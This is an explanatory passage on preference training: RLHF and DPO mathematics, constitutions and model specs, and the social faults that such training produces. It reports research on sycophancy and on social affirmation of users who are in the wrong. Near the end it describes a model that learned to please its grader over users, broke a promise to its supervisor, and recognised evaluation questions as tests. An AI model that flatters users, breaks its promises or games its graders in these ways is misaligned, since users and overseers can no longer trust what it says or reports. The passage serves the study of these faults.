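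The contractors first wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those replies. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the model the general manner of an assistant, and the later stages start from the resulting model.

In the next stage, the contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then built a reward model by taking a fine-tuned model and replacing the final layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to give higher numbers to the replies that the contractors had ranked higher.

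The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new human ratings. The language model wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) algorithm adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each exercise ended after one reply. Developers can repeat the last two stages by having people compare the improved model's replies and training a new reward model on the results.

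Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to follow. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should only use information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

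The results did not depend on which people had provided the training data. Raters who had provided none of it favoured InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. But all the raters came from the same two suppliers, and only 8.4% of the customers' prompts were chat, while nearly half asked for a piece of writing. The study is therefore strong evidence that preference training gets models to do what people ask, but weaker evidence about how well it teaches social behaviour such as comforting a worried tenant.

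### Turning choices into scores

Suppose a tenant writes to an assistant, "My landlord has put the rent up by £120 and I can't stop thinking about it." One reply sympathises and invites her to say more. The other explains how to check whether the increase is lawful. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the sympathetic reply and 40 the practical one.

Reward models usually convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

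P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A gap of 0 predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other.

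The training algorithm fits the scores by lowering the average of −ln P(the choice the rater made), which is smaller when the reward model gives that choice a higher probability. For the tenant's message, the best fit is the score gap at which the formula gives 60%, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

### The penalty for drifting

A reward model learns from replies that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as replies move away from these. If the language model chased the score without limit, it could end up writing strange text that the reward model happened to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and train the language model to maximise

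average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the replies that the trained model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily the change is penalised. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points of reward (0.1 × ln 10).

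The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took from earlier work:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities of all possible replies to the prompt add up to one. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution on the right-hand side. Training cannot change β ln Z, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the model matches that distribution exactly.

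Suppose these are the only two possible replies to the tenant, and the starting model gives each half the time. The reward gap is 0.41, so with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of sympathy over practical help by exp(4.05), or about 58. This raises the share of sympathetic replies from 50% to about 98%.

A mild preference among raters becomes a near certainty in the model, even with a penalty for drifting, because the objective rewards a high average score and does not reward matching the proportions of the vote. Suppose the practical reply scores 0 and the sympathetic one 0.41. A model that stays at 50/50 averages 0.20 with no penalty. If it shifts to giving the sympathetic reply 98% of the time, it averages 0.40 with a penalty of 0.06, for a higher net score of 0.34.

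The table gives the final share of the more popular reply for different values of β, again starting from 50/50.

| β | Raters split 55/45 | Raters split 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If β is 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either response, it learns to give each one in proportion to the share of annotators who preferred it. A lower β makes it favour the majority's choice more strongly. These figures are what training moves towards, but real training stops before reaching the exact solution, and changing the parameters for one prompt also affects others.

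The example replies in the first stage also matter, because they set the starting probabilities that the formula multiplies. A sympathetic reply that started at 5% would end at about 75%, but one that started at one in a million would still be very rare after the same multiplication. The model would hardly ever produce that reply during training for the reward model to score.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

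The same vote could come about in different ways. The raters might all have thought the replies were about equally good, with most leaning slightly towards sympathy. Or 60 of them might have strongly wanted sympathy and 40 strongly wanted practical help, because they imagined different tenants or would want different things themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 0.41 in both cases because it puts every reply on one scale and treats disagreement as chance variation.

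Which reply the model gives hardly matters in the first case, but it does in the second. Suppose the vote matches what real users want, so that of 100 tenants who send this message, 60 want sympathy and 40 want practical help. The starting model picks at random and gives the wrong kind of reply to about 50 of them. The trained model gives sympathy to about 98, regardless of what they want, so it gets about 40 wrong. That is an improvement, but almost all the mistakes now affect tenants who wanted practical help. About 39 of those 40 don't get it, compared with 20 before training.

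The outcome changes if the context distinguishes the two groups. One tenant might add, "He wants me to sign by Friday." Another might add, "I've just come off a double shift and I could scream." If most raters prefer practical help for the first message and sympathy for the second, the reward model can learn to score the replies differently for each message, and the language model learns to answer them differently. Training pushes the model towards the majority's choice in each context it can distinguish, so raters need to see whatever the model will see, including earlier messages. For the original message, a third reply that offers a sentence of sympathy and asks whether the tenant would like to go through her options might do better than either. Training can favour that reply only if the model sometimes writes it and the reward model scores it highly.

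The majority reply is a problem for simulation even when it is the kindest. The housing researcher who wants 40 practical tenants in every 100 needs replies in the same proportions as the vote, and this training does not preserve those proportions unless β happens to be high enough. Rafailov and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep replies varied, but it only partly does so.

### Direct preference optimisation

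RLHF requires a reward model, and the language model has to keep writing new replies throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward = β ln(new probability / starting probability) + β ln Z

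Calculating Z would mean adding up over every possible reply, which is far too expensive. But Z is the same for two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so Z cancels:

gap = β ln(new(A) / start(A)) − β ln(new(B) / start(B))

Here new(A) is the trained model's probability of writing reply A, and start(A) is the starting model's. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A, written entirely in terms of the two models. The algorithm can then adjust the language model directly, so that the choices in the preference data become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises

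loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−gap))]

where A is the reply that the rater chose. The language model takes over the work of the reward model, because the amount by which a reply has become more or less likely acts as its score.

In the tenant's case, the gap is 0 before training, so the model predicts a 50/50 vote, but the data contain a 60/40 vote. The loss falls as sympathy becomes more likely, until β times the logarithm of the odds equals 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds are then about 58 to 1, which is 98/2 again. DPO therefore favours the majority as strongly as RLHF does when both reach their exact solution.

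Each DPO training step makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model's implied scores put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests of sentiment control, summarisation and single replies in dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, adds that a poor reward model can badly affect everything trained on it, a risk that DPO avoids because it has no separate reward model.

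DPO suits someone with a fixed collection of comparisons and a modest budget, such as a researcher with a few thousand rated replies and an open model. Ideally, the starting model wrote the replies being compared. When the replies come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first train the starting model on the preferred ones, so that its own replies are closer to those in the comparisons.

RLHF makes more sense than DPO when a developer wants to keep scoring new replies. A reward model can score text that no person has rated, including text that shows habits the language model picked up partway through training. Developers can also use reward models to find where new human comparisons would help most. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing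 clips at random. A developer who uses DPO can also collect new comparisons, but only in separate rounds.

### What the training optimises

Apart from the penalty, RLHF maximises only the predicted approval of a rater who reads the prompt and the reply. DPO also optimises for this predicted approval, but without computing it separately.

This is only an indirect measure of what is good for the tenant. She may like a reply that doesn't help her. The rater is usually someone else, who has to guess from a few lines what she wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong. Raters also disagree, and in that study two raters who had supplied training data agreed 73% of the time. The reward model then predicts the raters' choices imperfectly. Nobody checks a month later whether the tenant kept her flat, so a reply can score well because it reads well. This is one source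 of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

The instructions given to raters change which replies they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing replies for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They deferred the harder question of when a model should refuse a request. They describe the resulting model as fitting the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it fits human values in general.

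Even so, raters' approval can teach a model a lot about users' intentions. The contractors who rated replies had to try to work out what each user wanted, so a reply that met an unstated need could beat one that only followed the words. A person who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and if raters regularly prefer a short list, the model learns to offer one. Across tens of thousands of prompts, it can learn many such patterns, including subtle ones such as when a remark about the cold calls for an offer to close the window.

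The score, however, depends only on the text of the reply. Suppose two models answer the tenant with the same sympathetic sentence. One has inferred that she is more anxious than confused, because she said she can't stop thinking about the increase. The other has learned to answer messages about landlords with sympathy. Both receive the same reward, because nobody has scored whether the model understood her. If the rater has misread her, training reinforces the misreading.

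Good preference data can narrow this gap. If the data include tenants who mention their landlord but plainly want a calculation, the second model will lose some comparisons and the first will not. But the data must contain such cases, and Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to skip prompts when it was very unclear what the user wanted. Skipping them is reasonable when training an assistant to follow instructions, but it removes some of the messages that require the most inference.

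Rating one reply at a time also leaves out how the person responds. If the tenant answers, "I didn't ask for sympathy," that is good evidence that the model misread her, but raters who see only the model's reply will miss it. Raters who compare longer stretches of dialogue can take it into account.

### Who supplies the preferences now

Developers use models as well as people to compare replies. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early form of this AI feedback, in which people write a rubric and an instruction-following model uses it to produce preference data for a particular quality, such as harmlessness. The training formulas stay the same, but the model being trained learns to produce replies that the rating model would prefer under the rubric.

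AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback and can be more consistent, which is not always an advantage. Suppose the rubric mentions warmth, and the AI rater picks the sympathetic reply 95 times out of 100. The reward gap rises from 0.41 to ln 19, or about 2.9, and the data no longer reflect most of the disagreement among people. The quality of the choices depends heavily on how the rubric is written. A rubric that told the rater to look for signs that the tenant wants practical help might produce better choices than the human vote did.

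Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained its models with written principles since 2023, under the name Constitutional AI. In January 2026 it replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses this constitution to write conversations in which the principles might matter, to write replies that fit them, and to rank possible replies. Anthropic can use these conversations, replies and rankings to train later models.

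*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for helpfulness that differs from a rater's immediate liking and from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what someone wants, "neither too literally nor too liberally", and consider their deeper goals, the standards they take for granted, their right to make their own decisions and their wellbeing. For the tenant, this would favour a reply that recognises her worry and helps her stay in her flat, without deciding for her whether to fight the increase. A rater applying this standard might reject a soothing reply that another rater would choose.

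Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to narrow rules. They fear that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs. It could then carry that attitude into other situations. They argue that preference training teaches the model about its own character as well as which reply to give, so the reasons behind a rule matter.

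Character training applies this idea directly by training the model towards a described personality. One example is Open Character Training, which Sturgeon and colleagues used on their historical characters. The target can also be an assistant's character, with a reply that fits the description compared against one that doesn't.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes people as the Spec's main audience. OpenAI uses the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, but leaves out the training methods because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

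On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

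The revised Spec also distinguishes what people approve of from what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond if they had missing information or a chance to think again, and then to leave the decision to them. If the tenant asks for help with a furious email to her landlord, the model might point out that she could regret sending it, but it should not treat its guess about her regret as her decision.

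Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The 60/40 vote shows why this matters for preference data. A rater needs no guidance to choose between a considerate reply and an insulting one, and the model will learn little from the choice. Guidance is most useful when both replies are reasonable and suit different people. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI was wrong to play down the instructions to love humanity and be curious, which used to have their own sections. OpenAI described the change as retiring advice on style, but he argues that the instructions are more than matters of style. In his view, the Spec remains a set of rules for action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character.

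A document describing how a model should behave does not guarantee that it will behave that way. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies might not always match the constitution. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. In its March account, OpenAI gave several reasons why models fall short of the Spec, including that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that has learned to sympathise whenever someone mentions a landlord may satisfy every human or AI rater, but wrongly offer sympathy when a landlord asks how to word a rent increase.

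## Recognising the social faults that preference training produces

A reply can win a preference comparison for a bad reason, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, and training then makes similar replies more common. The fault is hard to spot in a single conversation because people tend to like such replies. It is easier to see by comparing the model's answers to two messages that differ in one respect, or its behaviour with that of real people.

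### Agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to the preference data. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

Training amplifies this bias as it does any other mild preference. Suppose a tenant writes, "He still hasn't fixed the boiler, so I can just stop paying, right?" but her local law doesn't allow that. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer a reply that agrees with her, perhaps because it feels supportive. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the starting model agrees with her 20% of the time and β is 0.1, training raises that to 65% under the exact solution in the previous section.

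Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. In the notation used for the penalty earlier, their result for a single prompt is

change in the share of agreeing replies = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree, m₁ is the average of exp(reward / β) over those replies, and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small if the starting model almost never agrees.

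Because the averages are of exponentials, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while one in twenty agreeing replies is especially charming and scores 2, and the rest score 0. Correction has a much higher average reward, and with β at 1, training makes agreement rarer. But with β at 0.2, m₁ is about 1,100 and m₀ about 150, so training makes agreement more common. A developer who checks only the average reward would miss this.

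Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. They had told the model which side to take in the replies used to calculate the percentage, so the figure might differ for replies written without that instruction.

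On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correcting the user, and optimising it harder made the model less sycophantic. This result counts against the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the preferred one was better or just more agreeable. Comparisons do lose information, but they can still reflect a preference for the truth if the raters know the truth and value it.

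The choice of raters therefore matters. A rater may favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Itai Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared beliefs is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. They did not test this, but chatbot users do judge replies to their own prompts when they press the thumbs-up button.

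In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy.

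*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that prolonged strain at work also biases raters, changing which replies they reward whether or not those replies agree with the user.

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising on a given prompt is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀. For the tenant, this is 0.20, which equals the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among replies. Agreement is hard to detect because it can be implicit, and it is also hard to know which beliefs are false. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict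 tenants who are right.

### When the user likes being told they are right

Many requests for advice have no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user said, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them.

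One study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The Decoder recounts a case in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. These figures are for models of GPT-4o's generation, and later models may score differently.

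Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who got affirming replies with those who got disapproving ones.

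| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When people wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming replies. Neither the tone nor the label changed how much the replies affected people's judgement. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect.

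The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of each difference came from affirmation and how much from disapproval. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later made amends.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to their source, which is the most awkward result for preference training. If these participants had been supplying preference data, they would have taught the model to affirm them. Better instructions for raters won't help much if the raters are the users. A developer could ask someone outside the dispute to judge the advice, or ask the user again a month later. Asking the user later would come closer to rewarding the advice's effect on the relationship, but it is slow, and the answer would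 depend on much besides the advice.

A tester can check for this fault by describing the same dispute twice, once from each side. If the model tells the tenant that she was right to shout at the landlord and tells the landlord that he was right to shout back, it is siding with whoever is writing. For factual questions, the tester can ask the same question with no stated belief, then with a correct one and then with a wrong one. A model that disputes both the wrong belief and the correct one has only learned to disagree.

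### Warmth that costs accuracy

Raters may reward a warm manner for itself, so it matters whether warmth brings other changes with it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the model's replies to be warmer. The rewrites were meant to keep the content the same, and the training involved no preference data or reward for agreement.

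The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase averaged 7.4 points across models and tasks. It grew to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief, but shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

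To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models gave shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the rise in errors.

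Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that in human writing, warmth often goes with softening bad news and avoiding contradiction, so a model trained to be warm may learn those habits too. Preference training could cause the same problem by rewarding warmth, but this experiment did not test that. It also doesn't show that warmth must reduce accuracy, because the training replies weren't chosen to demonstrate kind disagreement. An obvious remedy to try is training on examples in which an upset user is wrong and the best reply corrects them gently.

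A tester can adapt the experiment to check a model by asking it questions with known answers in four versions: plain, with "I'm feeling low today" added, with a mistaken guess added, and with both. The tester then compares the error rate for each altered version with the rate for the plain questions.

### Approved conduct in place of actual conduct

For the housing researcher, a model can fail without misleading anyone. It only has to act as people think tenants should.

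Eilam Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this by asking models to predict what people had done in games. They compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and a preference-tuned model from the same developer. The main test used 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game with several rounds:

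- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value with each round.
- In persuasion, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer about a product's quality, and the buyer decided whether to believe it, 20 times over.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged prices and could walk away to another partner.
- In the repeated matrix games, two players each chose between two options for ten rounds. In one game betrayal paid better whatever the other player did, although both did better by cooperating. In the other, the players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes.

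The models predicted people's decisions instead of playing the games themselves. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then took its probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated these probabilities with the person's choices and tallied which model in each pair did better. They left out pairs in which either model gave the decision words too little probability or both predicted poorly.

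| Setting | Base model predicted better | Preference-tuned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games with several rounds, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the typical gap in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the matrix games.

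The last two rows of the table rule out the simplest explanation, which is that further training damaged the models generally. Preference-tuned models won by 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 one-shot games and by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between lotteries. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, they won 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between what people approve of and what they do. In a single game with a stranger, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. People's choices correlated 0.62 with this solution, preference-tuned models' predictions 0.41, and base models' predictions 0.28. After a few rounds, people start to punish low offers, repay generous ones and remember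 who lied. Raters would seldom endorse some of this behaviour, so training on their approval makes models less likely to predict it.

Prompting did not close the gap. In bargaining and negotiation, researchers gave the models naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional personas, and base models won 94–96% of comparisons with each persona. Base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons when researchers prompted for a prediction of what a human would do. The chat format did not explain the gap either, since base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received the same plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format.

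The people in the longer games were playing against language models. They weren't told this in three of the four kinds of game, and in the matrix games they knew their opponent might be artificial. They may still have reacted to an opponent that didn't bargain like a person. The decisions were also simple choices between two or three options. Most of the preference-tuned models had also had supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The results still show that a preference-tuned model is a poor default for predicting how a tenant will respond to a landlord's third message.

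### Simulated users who are too helpful

Writing a tenant's messages is harder than predicting yes or no. Kang (2026) argues in the Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* that researchers have blamed language models in general for faults that come from asking an assistant to play a user. A base model can continue a conversation in many different voices, whereas a preference-tuned model prompted to role-play a user produces a helpful assistant's version of one.

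Kang had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions write the person's next message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI. The study measured how closely a set of generated messages resembled a set of human ones, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95–0.97 on the three collections tested this way. The tuned versions scored lower, by varying amounts, and their repeated answers to the same prompt were more alike.

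In a travel-planning task, for example, people and models each played a user with a private list of wishes for the trip. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, the human said, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks," and the base model replied similarly. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted places that were Covid-friendly and had outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models expressed 2.8–6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9–1.2 for base models. Part of the gap comes from the counting, because base models paraphrased their wishes, which made them harder to spot, while tuned models copied the wording of the list.

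The tuned models' prompt contained little more than a statement that they were simulating a user. A careful persona such as Dana's, with its sample texts and its instruction to answer only half of a message, would probably do better, but Eilam Shapira and colleagues' results suggest it would not remove the problem.

Base models are harder to control because they have fewer safety restraints and depend on the format of the prompt. In the game experiments, they stopped giving usable answers when the researchers replaced the half-finished data record at the end of the prompt with a plainer ending. Kang therefore gives the base model a first-person life story to continue, instead of the instructions a preference-tuned model would get. The housing researcher could have a base model write many such stories and select a set whose narrators' ages and incomes match those of real tenants.

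Another remedy is to have the base model write several candidate messages and the tuned model pick one to send unchanged. In a test on booking conversations, Kang measured how far the order of moves, such as asking and informing, differed from the order in human dialogue. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the combination scored 0.28 over three turns. Base models of similar size scored about 0.33, and tuned ones scored between 0.32 and 0.39.

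A researcher can check whether preference training has made simulated tenants too agreeable by running the same opening many times and counting how often the tenants refuse, ignore a question, change the subject or hold a grudge. If real tenants do these things and simulated ones almost never do, the simulation reflects conduct that raters approve of.

### Guessing where a person would ask

Real users leave things out, but an assistant tested on users who state all their wishes at once never needs to ask a question. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) had models write the next turn in human dialogues, including emotional support and persuasion, and compared the results with what the people had said. They counted moves that establish shared understanding, such as asking what someone meant or acknowledging what they had said. The models'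 turns were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one. Training on common preference datasets made such moves even rarer.

Rating one reply at a time makes this likely. Suppose the tenant who couldn't stop thinking about the rent increase writes in, with the same 60/40 split between people who want sympathy and people who want practical help. A suitable reply is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one is worth 0, and the delay of answering a question first reduces that value by 0.2. Guessing sympathy is then worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.8. But a rater who sees only the first reply is comparing a complete answer with a question that hasn't helped her yet. If her message had made it 95% certain that she wanted sympathy, guessing would have been worth 0.95 and would have been the better choice.

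*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), also by Shaikh and colleagues, found a similar gap in logs of real use. Models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

Showing raters how a conversation continues can change which replies training rewards. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), Michael Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the user's answer and the model's next reply before collecting the preference, so raters could prefer a clarifying question because it led to a better answer. The objective was still to please raters, but models trained this way handled ambiguous questions better than models trained on ordinary comparisons of single replies.

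A fair test of a model's clarifying questions uses pairs of messages, one missing an essential fact and one including it. For example, a model may need to ask about the type of tenancy before answering "Can he put my rent up in May?", but it should answer the same message when the lease terms are attached. Testing only messages with missing facts would reward a model that always asks a question.

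### Pleasing the grader

In all the faults so far, the model has learned a habit that earned a high score. A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. When the grader and the user want the same thing, this looks identical to giving the user what they want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models were sensitive to the grader by changing what they believed about it. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to the grader.

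The documents need to give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that wrote code to suit the grader might have been trying to suit users. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

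They then applied it to four stages of a training run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify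 reports, gave a similar pattern.

This training used automatic graders and mostly concerned code, so it is indirect evidence about human raters and social behaviour. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation, but they did not test this. If so, the result would differ from sycophancy, because a model that pleases its grader would be blunt with the tenant if it inferred that the grader valued bluntness. Its behaviour would also be hard to predict once it inferred that nobody was grading.

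Asking a model whom it would side with is a weak check. Some models recognised such questions as tests and chose the user because they expected the grader to reward that. Changing the model's beliefs through fine-tuning avoids some of this problem but requires access to its parameters. Someone without that access can compare the model's replies to prompts that do and don't mention an evaluation, though it may suspect a test in both cases.

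### What better data can fix

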